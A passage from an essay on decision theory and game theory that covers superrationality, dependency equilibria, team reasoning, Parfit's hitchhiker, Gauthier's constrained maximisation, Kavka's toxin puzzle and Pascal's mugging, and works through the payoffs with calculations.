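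In 1983, Hofstadter asked twenty friends to send him a C (cooperate) or a D (defect), which would count as their move against each of the other nineteen. The payoffs were 5, 3, 1 and 0 in real dollars, so everyone would get $57 if they all cooperated and $19 if they all defected. Fourteen defected and got $43 each, and the six cooperators got $15 each. Some cooperated for reasons unrelated to his argument. One tossed a coin, and another didn't want a magazine to report that he had defected. Only 106 of the 190 pairs (56%) made the same choice, and 91 of those were pairs of defectors.

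Hofstadter's argument has a gap, because even if all rational players give the same answer, that answer could be D. Causal decision theorists think it is, and that two rational players will therefore get 1 each. Hofstadter reaches C by comparing the two outcomes in which everyone chooses alike, but CDT and EDT disagree about whether you should choose on that basis. He admits that "take your pick" is a misleading way to describe the choice between all C and all D, because the players are working out an answer, as the children were. But wishing that 49 were the answer to a division problem doesn't make it so, and it isn't clear how preferring $57 to $19 could make C the right answer here.

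### Equilibria that allow for correlation

The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn developed an alternative to Nash equilibrium called a dependency equilibrium, in which each player's probabilities for what the other will do can depend on her own choice. Any choice that a player might make has to be at least as good for her as the alternatives, judged by these conditional probabilities. For example, suppose that these are the probabilities of the four outcomes:

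| | She cooperates | She defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 3/15 | 2/15 |
| You defect | 2/15 | 8/15 |

If you cooperate, the chance that the other player does too is 3/5, so you get 1.8 on average. If you defect, the chance that she cooperates is 1/5, so you get 5 × 1/5 + 1 × 4/5, which is also 1.8. Neither choice is better for you, and the same is true for her, so this is a dependency equilibrium. Both players cooperating with certainty is another, because each can hold that if they defected, the other would almost certainly turn out to have defected too. But both players defecting with certainty is also a dependency equilibrium, so Spohn's concept allows cooperation without singling it out.

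Bonanno reports that Spohn's players think their choices may have a common cause, not that either choice causes the other. You and your copy have an obvious common cause, since you both got your way of thinking from the same original. Two strangers would need some other reason to think their choices had one.

Fourny (2017), in *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form*, extends Hofstadter's idea to games in which the players have different options or payoffs, so "choosing alike" may not mean anything. He assumes that both players are rational and correctly foresee each other's choices, and that they would still have been rational and correct if either had chosen differently. You can then find his solution by repeatedly crossing out outcomes.

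In the Prisoner's Dilemma, you can guarantee yourself at least 1 by defecting, so you would never knowingly accept 0. The same is true of the other player, so you cross out both outcomes in which somebody gets 0. In the outcomes that are left, cooperating gives you 3 and defecting gives you 1. You therefore cross out mutual defection too, and only mutual cooperation remains. This argument never mentions that the game is symmetric, so it also works for a game like this one:

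| | She goes left | She goes to the centre | She goes right |
|---|---|---|---|
| You choose top | 6, 8 | 1, 2 | 4, 4 |
| You choose middle | 3, 1 | 0, 7 | 2, 3 |
| You choose bottom | 7, 0 | 8, 5 | 5, 6 |

If neither of you randomises, the only Nash equilibrium is bottom-right, which gives you 5 and her 6. Fourny's solution first eliminates every outcome that gives either of you less than you can guarantee yourselves, which is 5 for you (by choosing bottom) and 3 for her (by choosing right). This leaves top-left, bottom-centre and bottom-right. Among these, top guarantees you 6 and left guarantees her 8, and only top-left gives both of you that much. You would get 7 by switching to bottom if she stayed on the left, but she would then get 0, and Fourny assumes she would have anticipated the switch.

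This method leaves at most one outcome, and no player could do better than that outcome without another doing worse. In some games it leaves none. Fourny tried 12 million games with three options for each player and found a solution in 9 million. The method doesn't allow players to randomise, and it doesn't cover games in which a player is indifferent between two outcomes.

The larger problem is the assumption of perfect foresight. Fourny cites a thought experiment by the psychologist Richard Shiffrin that comes close to satisfying it, in which one person chooses for both players in turn and takes a drug in between that wipes her short-term memory. Ordinary players are much less predictable. Fourny replies that players only have to believe his assumptions, whether or not they are true. But if a player believes them and her partner doesn't, she will cooperate, her partner will defect, and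 she will get 0.

### Team reasoning without correlation

The reasoning above about playing against a near-copy doesn't require you to care what happens to it. Team reasoning, a theory developed by Michael Bacharach, Robert Sugden and Natalie Gold, instead starts from a shared aim. A team reasoner works out which combination of choices is best for the group and does her part in it.

Suppose the two players want to maximize their total winnings. The total is 6 if both cooperate, 5 if one does and 2 if neither does. With these payoffs, cooperating raises the total whatever the other player does, from 5 to 6 if she cooperates and from 2 to 5 if she defects. So you don't need to know how likely she is to match you, and her choice needn't be evidence about yours. The correlation argument, by contrast, applies to two perfectly selfish copies but not to two devoted friends whose choices are independent.

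Team reasoning is more than a preference for a higher total payoff. People with that preference were never in a Prisoner's Dilemma, but sharing an aim isn't always enough to achieve it. The two selves in the previous section received identical payoffs and could still get stuck going left for 1 each, when going right would have got them a million. Bacharach used games of this kind to argue that people sometimes reason as members of a group. A team reasoner sees that it is best for both selves to go right.

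A player may still need some assurance that the others are thinking the same way. Hofstadter describes a game that his friend Bob Wolf invented, in which twenty people each have a button. Anyone who presses it gets $100. If nobody presses, everyone gets $1,000, but if anybody does, those who held back get nothing. All twenty would like nobody to press, but if each of the others is 88% likely to hold back, the chance that all nineteen do is only about 9%. Holding back is then worth about $88 on average, less than the $100 from pressing. Hofstadter said he would hold back without hesitation, and Wolf said he would press.

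Sugden requires team members to have reason to believe that the others are also reasoning as a team. In Bacharach's theory, some players might not be, and what the remaining members should do depends on how likely that is. A near-copy can help, because if you are a team reasoner, she probably is too. That makes it safer to act on the shared aim, but your reason to cooperate is the aim itself, which something could lack even if its choices matched yours perfectly.

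### How people treat the other participant

In 1992, the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky published experiments on how people choose in both problems. Eighty Princeton students played a series of games on a computer, each against a different person, and some of the games were Prisoner's Dilemmas. Each player got 75 points if both cooperated and 30 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 85 and the cooperator got 25. Each student met the same dilemma three times, scattered among other games: once without knowing the other player's choice, once after learning that the other player had defected, and once after learning that the other player had cooperated.

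| What the student knew about the other player | Students who cooperated |
|---|---|
| She had defected | 3% |
| She had cooperated | 16% |
| Nothing | 37% |

People cooperated most often when they didn't know what the other player had done. In about a quarter of cases, a student defected when she knew the other player had defected, defected when she knew the other player had cooperated, and cooperated when she didn't know. That is strange if she was choosing by consequences, since she would have defected whatever she learned.

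Kindness or reciprocity can't easily explain this, because both should make people most cooperative towards someone who has just cooperated with them. The correlation argument fits better, because your own choice may seem to be a sign of what the other player has done, but gives you no further evidence once you know. With these payoffs, an evidential decision theorist would cooperate if she thought the chance that the other player's choice matched hers was above 4/7, or about 57%.

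A fixed wish to maximise the joint total explains the results less well. When students knew the other player had cooperated, 84% of them defected, even though cooperating would have raised the total from 110 points to 150. Shafir and Tversky suggested that people may look for the best joint outcome while the result seems to depend on both players, then think about themselves once the other's choice is settled. If they are right, people may stop reasoning as a team once they learn the other player's choice.

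Shafir and Tversky also gave students a version of Newcomb's problem with a computer program as the predictor. Box A held 20 points, and Box B held either 250 points or nothing. The students read that the program had analysed their earlier choices and had put the 250 points in Box B only if it predicted that they would take that box alone. They also read that 92% of people who took only Box B had found the points there, compared with 17% of those who took both boxes. By those figures, taking Box B alone is worth 230 points on average and taking both is worth 62.5. Of the students, 65% took only Box B and 35% took both.

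Shafir and Tversky called this "quasi-magical" thinking. They believed that many of the students acted as if they could change what was in the box, without actually thinking they could. An evidential decision theorist would object to the name, since her theory recommends taking one box. The experiment can't settle that dispute, because both explanations predict the same choice.

Nearly two-thirds of the students gave up 20 points they could have taken, even though the program could gain nothing from their restraint and had no later move in which to repay it. This suggests that people don't need to see the other participant as a partner to choose this way. The difference between 65% and 37% doesn't show that people would rather cooperate with a program than with a person, because the prizes were different and the students had a record of the program's accuracy but no comparable information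 about the other players.

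## Parfit's hitchhiker: a predictor who gains from the deal

Unlike Shafir and Tversky's computer program, the predictor in Parfit's hitchhiker gains if you make the costly choice, because that choice is to pay her.

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagines that your car breaks down in a desert at midnight, and the only other driver is a stranger. You offer her a large reward to take you home, but you can't pay until you get there. You are "transparent", meaning that you can't lie convincingly, because a blush or your tone of voice always gives you away. You are also "never self-denying", meaning that you never do what you believe will be worse for you. Once you were home, paying would be worse for you, so you know that you would break your promise. The stranger can see this too, so you spend the night in the desert.

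Parfit says little else about the stranger. A later version by the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in the AI Alignment Forum's *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, makes the driver perfectly selfish and extremely good at reading faces. Its traveller is running out of water and will soon die.

### Working backwards from the town

Suppose that the rescue is worth $1,000,000 to you, the fare is $100, and the trip costs the driver $20. She moves first:

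- She leaves you in the desert. You get $0 and she gets $0.
- She drives you to town, and you then choose:
  - You pay. You get $999,900 and she gets $80.
  - You refuse. You get $1,000,000 and she loses $20.

Backward induction starts with the last choice and works back to the first. In town, you are $100 better off refusing to pay, so you refuse if you care only about your own payoff. The driver can work this out in the desert. She expects to lose $20 if she takes you, so she leaves you there. You both get nothing, although a rescue followed by payment would have made you $999,900 better off and her $80 better off.

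Parfit argues that you can't escape by deciding, while still in the desert, that you will pay, because you can't decide to do something you know you won't do. If you know that you are never self-denying, you know that you will refuse when the time comes.

A causal decision theorist has the same trouble. According to the AI Alignment Forum, she dies in the desert because she knows that she would refuse to pay once in town, where nothing she does can put her back in the desert. An evidential decision theorist does no better if she waits until she reaches town to choose. Being someone who would pay is good evidence in the desert that the driver will take her, but in town she already knows that the driver took her, so refusing is no longer evidence that she will be left behind. The puzzle resembles a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, in which you can see the $1 million before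 you decide whether to take the extra $1,000.

### What the driver wants

The driver passes all three tests for a player. She can stop or drive on, she prefers $80 to nothing and nothing to a $20 loss, and she chooses based on what she expects you to do in town. With these payoffs, taking you is worthwhile for her if she thinks you are more than 20% likely to pay.

Unlike Newcomb's predictor, the driver would also respond to a change in the stakes. If the trip cost her $150, she would leave you behind even if she were sure you would pay the $100. She gains nothing from an honest refusal, whereas a predictor that wants only accuracy does equally well with an honest two-boxer or a one-boxer.

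Any fare between $20 and $1,000,000 leaves both you and the driver better off than if she drove on, so the two of you can bargain over the price. If you would honour any deal that was better than dying, she could ask for $999,999. But you might have some bargaining power too. If she could see that you had a 21% chance of paying the $100 and would not change your mind, she would still make an average profit of $1 by taking you, and the trip would cost you only $21 on average. Splitting the gain equally would put the fare at $500,010.

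If a machine drove people to town whenever it detected that they would pay $100, you would have nothing to negotiate, but you would still have the same reason to be someone who pays.

### Binding yourself

The ordinary remedy is commitment. The economist Thomas Schelling explained in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) how you can gain by giving up some of your options, as long as the other side can see that you've given them up and can't easily get them back. Suppose you give the driver your watch, worth $150 to you, to hold until you pay. Refusing to pay would then leave you with $999,850, while paying would leave you with $999,900. So you will pay, and she can work this out without trusting you or reading your face.

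Even a causal decision theorist can accept this remedy, because it makes paying the best option once you reach town. But it doesn't help if you have nothing to hand over and there is no court to enforce a contract.

You can also commit yourself by changing what you are like. Parfit calls one example "Schelling's Answer to Armed Robbery". A robber threatens to shoot a man's children one by one unless the man opens his safe. The police are at least fifteen minutes away, and the robber will probably kill the whole family even if he gets the gold inside, because they could identify his car. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, and he begs the robber to go ahead. Threats and torture no longer work on him, so the robber can only flee. Parfit thinks it was clearly rational to take the drug.

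The traveller could similarly make herself trustworthy, so that she would keep her promises even when doing so is worse for her. She would do better still by seeming trustworthy while remaining ready to cheat, but a transparent person can't do that.

### Constrained maximisation

The philosopher David Gauthier argued in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) that being trustworthy can benefit a person even if people sometimes misjudge one another. His argument, which Esmaeili (2021) sets out in *Prisoner's Dilemma in Maximization constrained*, compares two dispositions. A straightforward maximiser does whatever is best for him given what the others will do. A constrained maximiser does her part in a joint plan if the result would be nearly fair and optimal and she expects the others to do their parts. "Optimal" here means that nobody could do better without somebody else doing worse. If she thinks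 she is dealing with straightforward maximisers, she acts like one.

Among transparent people, constrained maximisers can do better than straightforward maximisers. Constrained maximisers get the benefits of cooperating with one another, but they can tell what a straightforward maximiser is like and won't cooperate with him, so he never gets more than the payoff for not cooperating. He can exploit them only if they can't tell what he is like. Among straightforward maximisers, both types do equally well.

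Gauthier thought that real people are "translucent", meaning that others can judge their dispositions with better than chance accuracy but not with certainty. Let the payoffs be 1 for exploiting someone, c for mutual cooperation, n for no cooperation and 0 for the victim of exploitation. He then uses three probabilities:

- p is the probability that two constrained maximisers who meet will recognise each other and cooperate.
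- q is the probability that a constrained maximiser who meets a straightforward one will fail to recognise him while he recognises her, so that he exploits her.
- r is the probability that a randomly chosen person is a constrained maximiser.

Everyone can expect at least n, apart from the victims of exploitation. A constrained maximiser gains c − n whenever she cooperates and loses n whenever someone exploits her. A straightforward maximiser gains 1 − n whenever he exploits someone. Their expected payoffs are:

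Constrained: n + rp(c − n) − (1 − r)qn

Straightforward: n + rq(1 − n)

To find when the first is larger, subtract n from both, move the exploitation term to the other side and divide by rq(c − n):

p/q > (1 − n)/(c − n) + (1 − r)n/[r(c − n)]

The first term on the right compares the gain from exploiting someone with the gain from cooperating. The second reflects the danger of meeting straightforward maximisers, and it shrinks as constrained maximisers become more common.

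Suppose the payoffs are 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, and half the population are constrained maximisers. The first term is then 2 and the second is 1, so recognition has to be more than three times as likely as exploitation. If p is 0.8 and q is 0.2, constrained maximisers average 0.43 and straightforward ones 0.40. If p is 0.6 and q is 0.3, constrained maximisers do worse, averaging 0.38 against 0.43. The ratio has to be above 11 when only one person in ten is a constrained maximiser, and above 2 however common they are. Gauthier therefore thought it irrational not to develop your ability to judge whether others are sincere.

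The hitchhiker needs much less than this. The driver goes first, so she can't take the hitchhiker's money and leave him in the desert, and the second term disappears. The first term is 1,000,000/999,900, or about 1.0001, so even a tiny advantage in getting rescued is worth the fare. For example, if drivers rescue 60% of the people who would pay and 50% of those who wouldn't, those who would pay average $599,940 and the others average $500,000.

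A constrained maximiser doesn't cooperate with straightforward maximisers, but this needn't stop her from paying a selfish driver. Gauthier makes that exception so that they can't exploit her, and by the time she has to pay, the driver has already brought her to town. He also has her keep only bargains that are nearly fair, because if she kept every bargain that left her slightly better off, people would offer her only a tiny share of the gains. She could therefore turn down the $999,999 fare, though she would be risking her life on the driver believing her.

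In *Translucent Players*, Capraro and Halpern (2016) use a related idea to explain why people cooperate in experiments. Their players think that if they switch to defecting, the other player may notice, perhaps by sensing their guilt, and respond. This belief could keep a traveller honest in the desert, but once she is in town, the driver can no longer respond by leaving her behind.

### Choosing a disposition while others keep theirs

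In his calculation, Gauthier takes other people's dispositions as given, much as Crusoe takes the weather. Sobel (1987), in *Straight Versus Constrained Maximization*, quotes him as calling constrained maximisation "a disposition for strategic choice that would be parametrically chosen", and asks what happens if your choice of disposition affects other people's dispositions.

Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, argues that Gauthier's reasoning, the best-known argument for becoming a cooperative player, applies only to one person entering a population of simple rule-followers, who are not rational actors. If two rational people face each other, both will choose constrained maximisation only under very demanding assumptions.

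The hitchhiker case avoids part of this difficulty because only the traveller has to become trustworthy. A driver who is a straightforward maximiser will still stop for someone she expects to pay.

### Whether it is rational to pay

Suppose you have made yourself trustworthy, the driver has taken you to town, and you are about to hand over the $100. MacIntosh's *Two Gauthiers?* outlines Gauthier's argument in two steps. First, it is rational to acquire the cooperative disposition, because having it gives you the highest utility you can practically attain. Second, once you have the disposition, it is rational to act on it. The main objection is to the second step, since a disposition may be worth having even though some of the acts it produces are irrational.

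Gauthier replies that we should assess dispositions first. A disposition is rational if having it maximises your utility, and an act that expresses a rational disposition is rational too. His example is the Foole in Hobbes's *Leviathan*, who thinks it reasonable to make agreements and then break them when it suits him. If others can tell what the Foole is like, they won't make agreements with him, so he does worse by his own standard.

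Parfit denies that an act is rational just because it comes from a disposition that was rational to acquire. It was rational for the father to take the drug, and it would be irrational for him to sober up while the robber was still in the house. But begging the robber to kill his children is still irrational. Parfit calls this "rational irrationality". He thinks that a self-interested person could likewise have good reason to become trustworthy, even if it would not be rational to keep a promise that left them worse off.

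Suppose that the theory that you should always do what is best for yourself tells you to start believing that it is rational to keep costly promises. Parfit argues that this advice doesn't support the belief. If the theory is true, the belief is false because the two conflict, and if the theory is false, its advice is no evidence for the belief. He argues in the same way about a policy of ignoring threats. He allows that there may be other grounds for thinking it rational to keep a costly promise.

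Dean (1997), in *A Defence Of Constrained Maximization*, reports a further objection from MacIntosh, that once your partner has cooperated, you would do best to go back to being a straightforward maximiser. Then even if acts did inherit their rationality from dispositions, the rational disposition for the traveller once she is in town would be one that led her to refuse to pay. She can give up her earlier disposition as soon as she gets out of the car, whereas the father can't safely give up his until the robber leaves.

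Dean thinks Gauthier can answer both objections. Parfit's dilemma requires straightforward and constrained maximisation to be incompatible, but they give the same advice about parametric choices, and choosing a policy can be a parametric choice. Straightforward maximisation could therefore be right about which policy to adopt even if constrained maximisation is the correct theory overall. Dean admits that this doesn't settle the more general question of whether a policy's usefulness makes the acts it requires rational. He replies to MacIntosh that it is perverse to say the best policy for a situation becomes the wrong one just because that situation arises.

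Dean is right that the traveller learns nothing surprising when she arrives in town. But someone who refuses to pay can agree that paying was the best policy to have in the desert. She only has to claim that she is now $100 better off if she doesn't pay, which is true. Parfit therefore seems to have the better argument about the act itself, at least if rationality means doing what is best for yourself from now on. He and Gauthier disagree less in practice, since both think the traveller should make herself trustworthy if she can, and a trustworthy person pays.

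### The toxin puzzle

In *The Toxin Puzzle*, Kavka (1983) describes someone who has the traveller's difficulty but owes nothing to anyone. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a vial of toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A brain scanner will check your intention, and if you pass, the money will be in your account by the morning. You don't have to drink the toxin to keep the money.

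If a day's illness is as bad for you as losing $100, your payoffs are the same as the traveller's. The other participant's are very different:

| | You | The driver | The billionaire |
|---|---|---|---|
| You don't get the rescue or the million | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| You get it, then pay or drink | $999,900 | $80 | −$1,000,000 |
| You get it, then refuse | $1,000,000 | −$20 | −$1,000,000 |

By tomorrow afternoon, you will have no reason to drink the toxin. You know this tonight, so you can't sincerely intend to drink it. If you plan to form the intention and change your mind after midnight, you don't really have the intention. Kavka explains that intentions are dispositions to act, based on reasons for the act itself. The million dollars gives you a reason to intend to drink the toxin but no reason to drink it, and you can't intend whatever you like, any more than you can believe whatever you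 like. Parfit's traveller has the same problem. She knows she won't pay, so she can't decide to pay.

In Kavka's story, your son, a Pentagon strategist, suggests arranging a penalty for not drinking. You could sign an agreement to give everything you own to your least favourite political party, or hire a hitman to kill you. Your daughter, a lawyer, finds that the billionaire's contract forbids such arrangements, as well as hypnosis and deliberate forgetting. The driver, by contrast, wants her $100, so she would welcome anything that made you more likely to pay.

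In *Mathematizing the Toxin Puzzle*, Wapner (2024) replaces the perfect scanner with a fallible lie detector. He puts the accuracy of current methods at about 70% to 80%. At 75%, a sincere statement that you intend to drink would win the million three times out of four, and a lie would win it one time in four. You would gain a great deal by being sincere, but you still have no reason to drink. Wapner concludes that the action his model recommends is irrational.

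### What you owe the driver

The argument from policy applies to both puzzles, because before the driver decides, and before midnight, it is best to be someone who will later accept the loss. The traveller's case for paying may feel stronger than the case for paying Omega in counterfactual mugging, because her policy has saved her life, whereas the person facing Omega has received nothing. But once she is in town, she would keep that benefit even if she refused to pay, so the objection to paying at that point still applies.

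The other grounds for cooperating do less to support paying. The driver makes no later move, so you can't expect her to reciprocate unless you may need her help again. Correlation stops mattering once you are in town. Team reasoning favours the rescue but doesn't clearly favour paying. You and the driver together gain $999,980 whether or not you pay, so a team that cared only about the total would be indifferent. A driver who reasoned as a member of that team would have taken you for free.

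The driver spent $20 because she expected you to keep your word, which gives you another reason to pay. Refusing would leave her worse off than if she had never stopped, whereas pouring the toxin away leaves nobody worse off, and the billionaire told you that you could.

Constrained maximisation, as defined above, also distinguishes the two cases. Paying the fare completes a plan from which both sides gain. Drinking the toxin makes the drinker ill and benefits nobody, so it isn't part of an optimal plan. A constrained maximiser would therefore pay the driver but pour the toxin away, and because she knows this at midnight, she won't get the million.

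## Pascal's mugging: a long shot or a dealing with a mugger

The driver in Parfit's hitchhiker helps first and relies on the traveller to pay later. In Pascal's mugging, a stranger asks you to take a similar risk by handing over money now because of what he says he will do afterwards. You are almost certain he is lying, but the stakes he describes are so large that paying still has the higher expected utility.

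Pascal's mugging is named after Pascal's Wager, the seventeenth-century argument that you should bet on God because any chance of an infinite reward is worth a finite sacrifice. Counterfactual mugging is a different problem despite the similar name, because Omega is honest by stipulation and the chance involved is one half.

### The threat and the promise

In Eliezer Yudkowsky's version, from *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), a stranger demands five dollars and makes a threat. He says that our world is a computer simulation and that, if you refuse, he will use magic powers from outside it to create and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. The arrows are Donald Knuth's notation for very large numbers. In this notation, 3↑↑3 is 3 to the power of 27, or about 7.6 trillion. The next number, 3↑↑↑3, is a tower of exponents, 3 to the power of 3 to the power of 3 and so on, with about 7.6 trillion threes in it. The number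 in the threat, 3↑↑↑↑3, is incomparably larger still.

Yudkowsky worried about an AI that judges hypotheses by their simplicity. He had in mind a formal theory called Solomonoff induction, in which a hypothesis loses half its probability for every extra bit in the shortest computer program that describes it. If the stranger's story took a million bits, its probability would be about 1 divided by a number with 301,000 digits. But a tower of four threes has 3.6 trillion digits, and you can describe it in a few words. The number of lives at stake can therefore grow much faster than the probability of the story shrinks.

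In *Pascal's mugging*, Bostrom (2009) turned the threat into a promise. A mugger who has forgotten his gun offers to bring Pascal double the contents of his wallet tomorrow, then ten times the contents. Pascal gives him a 1-in-1,000 chance of keeping his word, so the mugger offers 2,000 times the contents. Pascal points out that he is much less likely to receive 20,000 livres than 100, because the man probably doesn't have that kind of money.

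The mugger then claims to be an Operator of the Seventh Dimension who can magically provide any finite amount of happiness. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger has these powers and would keep any promise at one in 10 quadrillion (10⁻¹⁶). Pascal values his wallet at one happy day, and he thinks that twice as many happy days are always twice as good. The mugger offers him 1,000 quadrillion (10¹⁸) happy days. Pascal hands over the wallet because the offer is worth 100 happy days on average, a net gain of 99.

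### A gamble with one chooser

If you treat this as a single-agent decision problem, the mugger is just the source of a gamble. You pay c for a probability p of getting V, and you should accept if pV is greater than c. However small p is, some V is large enough to make the gamble worth accepting. In *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations*, Hájek and Jackson call the general view by its usual name, fanaticism, which holds that for any finite good and any probability above zero, there is some larger finite good such that getting it with that probability is better than getting the first good for certain.

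One remedy is to put a limit on utility. If nothing could be worth more to Pascal than a trillion happy days, the mugger's offer would be worth at most 0.0001 of a day to him. But it is hard to decide where to set the limit. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging*, an essay on gwern.net, points out that a high limit leaves you open to some muggings, while an immortal person with a low limit would eventually reach it and have no reason to do anything more.

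Another remedy is to assign a lower probability to the mugger's promise as the promised reward grows. Baumann (2009), in *Counting on numbers*, argued for this against Bostrom, and Pascal himself reasons this way about the 20,000 livres. *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem*, a 2010 post on LessWrong, objects that the mugger would use the same magic for a large reward as for a small one. If you have already granted that he may be able to provide any amount, a larger promise gives you little reason to lower your estimate.

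The economist Robin Hanson suggested lowering the probability anyway, because very few people can be in a position to decide the fate of vast numbers of others. If your chance of being in that position for N people is about 1 in N, a larger N no longer makes the threat more serious. But *Notes on Pascal’s Mugging* objects that the same rule would make us absurdly pessimistic about global warming. Anything we do about it could affect trillions of people yet to be born, so we would have to start by assuming a one-in-trillions chance of making any difference.

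You could also treat all sufficiently small probabilities as zero. The same essay describes a hypothetical friend who does this with any probability of 1/20 or less. He thinks he can't lose a bet in which you roll a twenty-sided die and pay him a penny unless it lands on 20, in which case he owes you a fortune.

### The mugger names the number

None of these remedies depends on who is making the offer. But the mugger in Bostrom's dialogue chooses the prize after asking Pascal for a probability, and he makes it 100 times larger than he needs to. If Pascal had said one in 10³⁰, the mugger could have offered 10³² happy days, which would have been no harder for him unless he meant to deliver them.

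The mugger is a player by the three tests used for the pursuer and the thermostat. He can choose whom to approach and what to promise, he wants the wallet, and he sets the amount he promises according to what he expects Pascal to accept. His decision therefore depends on the probability Pascal assigns to the promise, whereas the weather doesn't depend on anyone's estimate of the chance of rain.

*How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* (Hiller and Hasan 2023) continues the dialogue with a more careful Pascal. He refuses to give a probability before hearing the prize, because that would be like competing to name the higher number and agreeing to go first. So the mugger asks for a formula that covers every possible prize. Pascal says that the chance of receiving x days of bliss is 1 in 1,000,000 × (x + 1,000). The chance then shrinks about as fast as the prize grows, so the expected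 value of any promise is less than a millionth of a day of bliss.

The mugger responds by changing the offer. Pascal has guessed that each extra day makes a promise half as likely, so the mugger says that for each extra day, his boss will double the number of colleagues silently making the same promise. The two effects cancel, and each possible size of promise now adds up to a millionth of a day to the total. There are infinitely many sizes, so the total is infinite, even if Pascal gives the story about the boss only one chance in 1,000 quadrillion.

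Pascal could switch to a formula that falls faster, but the mugger could invent a more powerful boss. Hiller and Hasan have Pascal admit that his only reason for choosing one formula over another is that he wants to keep his wallet.

The mugger can also split his request into smaller ones. If your probabilities fall faster than the prizes grow, you might refuse to pay $20 for one enormous promise but accept 2,000 smaller promises at a penny each. *Notes on Pascal’s Mugging* uses this example to argue that your probability should fall in exact proportion as the prize grows, so that describing the same deal differently never changes your answer.

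### Honest claimants and opportunists

A mugger also decides whether to approach you, and he is more likely to do so if he has heard that you pay. In a simple model of this effect, you adopt a policy of paying either everyone who makes this kind of promise or no one, and people find out which policy you have adopted.

- Honest claimants, who would really deliver a prize worth V, arrive at an average rate of h a year, whatever your policy is.
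- Opportunists, who will deliver nothing, arrive at a rate of n a year if you pay.
- Each payment costs you c.

Refusing everyone gets you nothing and costs you nothing, since an opportunist you turn away only wastes a little of your time. A policy of paying gains hV a year on average and costs c(h + n). Paying is therefore worth it when:

V > c(1 + n/h)

Let h be 10⁻¹², so an honest claimant appears about once in a trillion years. Let n be 100, or about two opportunists a week, and let each ask for $5. The prize then has to be worth more than about $500 trillion.

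Someone who ignored the effect of her own policy would accept promises that are too small. Suppose she has always refused, and meets only one opportunist a year. She estimates that one claimant in a trillion is honest and concludes that any promise above $5 trillion is worth paying $5 for. She starts paying people who promise $10 trillion, expecting to gain an average of $10 a year for $5. Once word gets round, a hundred people a year ask her for $5, so she spends $500 a year and still gains an average of $10.

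This explains much of what seems foolish about paying. In the comments on *Pascal’s Mugging as an epistemic problem*, one reader objects that if you give this mugger $10, anyone in the world can take $10 from you by the same argument, as often as they like. A commenter on *Alternate approaches to Pascal’s Mugging*, another LessWrong post, adds that if someone can get $5 out of you by naming a large enough number, they can get your house, or your obedience for the rest of your life, by naming a larger one.

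But an opportunist who knows the bar is $500 trillion can promise a quadrillion. If honest claimants who would deliver a quadrillion are as common as the model assumes, paying gains an average of $1,000 a year and costs $500. V is the amount an honest claimant would deliver, not the amount an opportunist promises. If Pascal were sure that nobody could deliver more than $1 trillion, he should refuse everyone, however much they promised, but he isn't sure of any such limit. Unless he thinks that honest claimants become rarer at least as fast as their prizes grow, some prize will clear the bar.

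Strategic reasoning does give him a reason to be more suspicious of large promises. If you pay only for promises above a certain size, opportunists will all make promises above that size, so the ratio n/h will be worst for exactly the claims you were going to accept. But the number of opportunists is limited. If all eight billion people alive asked you for $5 every day, n would be about 3 × 10¹² and the bar would rise to about $1.5 × 10²⁵, but a mugger could easily promise more than that.

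The risk of running out of money doesn't change this either. A commenter on *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* calculated that if you had all the money in the world and paid $10 for each one-in-a-quadrillion chance, you would be 94% likely to go broke before anyone delivered. An expected-utility maximiser with unbounded utility would still accept the remaining 6% chance if the prize were large enough. So the model explains why muggers would exploit her, and why she should refuse many offers that look good one at a time, but it doesn't stop her from paying.

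### Planning for the next mugger

In *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell 2022), Pascal fails to protect himself by deciding what to do before he meets a mugger. His friend Arnauld warns him about a gang that preys on people whose utility has no limit. The muggers always ask for a probability and then name a big enough prize. Pascal is delighted that he may get more of these offers. He makes a plan and resolves to stick to it, but the plan is to accept, because each offer he expects to accept tomorrow already looks good to him today.

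Arnauld then asks how sure Pascal is that he will judge the probabilities correctly. Suppose half of all muggers have a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of being honest and half have a 10⁻²⁰ chance, and Pascal can't tell which are which. Each mugger asks for his estimate and promises a prize large enough that, by that estimate, the offer is worth 1.5 times the price of the wallet. The true average chance is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ whatever Pascal guesses. If he guesses 10⁻¹⁶, the offer is really worth about 0.75 of a wallet, and he should plan to refuse. If he guesses 10⁻²⁰, the mugger has to promise 10,000 times as much, and the offer is really worth about 7,500 wallets.

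Pascal should therefore turn away the muggers who seem relatively honest and pay those who seem especially dishonest. This is bizarre, as Pascal himself recognizes. A more realistic model of his errors improves the result a little. He should then refuse some offers that seem worth 100 times the price but accept similar ones that seem worth 1,000 times the price. Allowing for mistakes changes how large a prize must be to justify paying, but some prize is always large enough.

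Russell concludes that the gang presents a practical problem about estimating small probabilities and a theoretical problem about whether tiny chances of huge benefits can justify a sacrifice. In the dialogue, Pascal's plan does not affect how many muggers he meets. If it did, as in the model above, he would have a further reason to refuse, but the theoretical problem would remain.

### Refusing threats

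A policy of refusing looks more promising against Yudkowsky's version, because it might prevent the threat. *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* claims that the puzzle disappears if you commit in advance to ignoring all blackmail and accepting only trades that benefit both sides. Whether this works depends on who is making threats. Let L be the harm the stranger describes, measured in dollars.

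| Who might threaten you | If people know you pay | If people know you refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Bluffers with no powers | You lose $5 each time | You lose nothing |
| Capable people who threaten only those who would pay | You lose $5 each time | They don't threaten you, and you lose nothing |
| Capable people who threaten everyone | You lose $5 each time | You lose L each time |

In the first two rows, refusing is better however large L is. The capable person in the second row makes threats for money, so they gain nothing by threatening someone who won't pay. This is why the father in Parfit's robbery case took the drug.

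The third row brings the difficulty back. Let k be the yearly rate at which people of this kind turn up, and let n be the rate for the other two kinds put together when you pay. Refusing costs you kL a year and paying costs c(k + n), so paying is better when:

L > c(1 + n/k)

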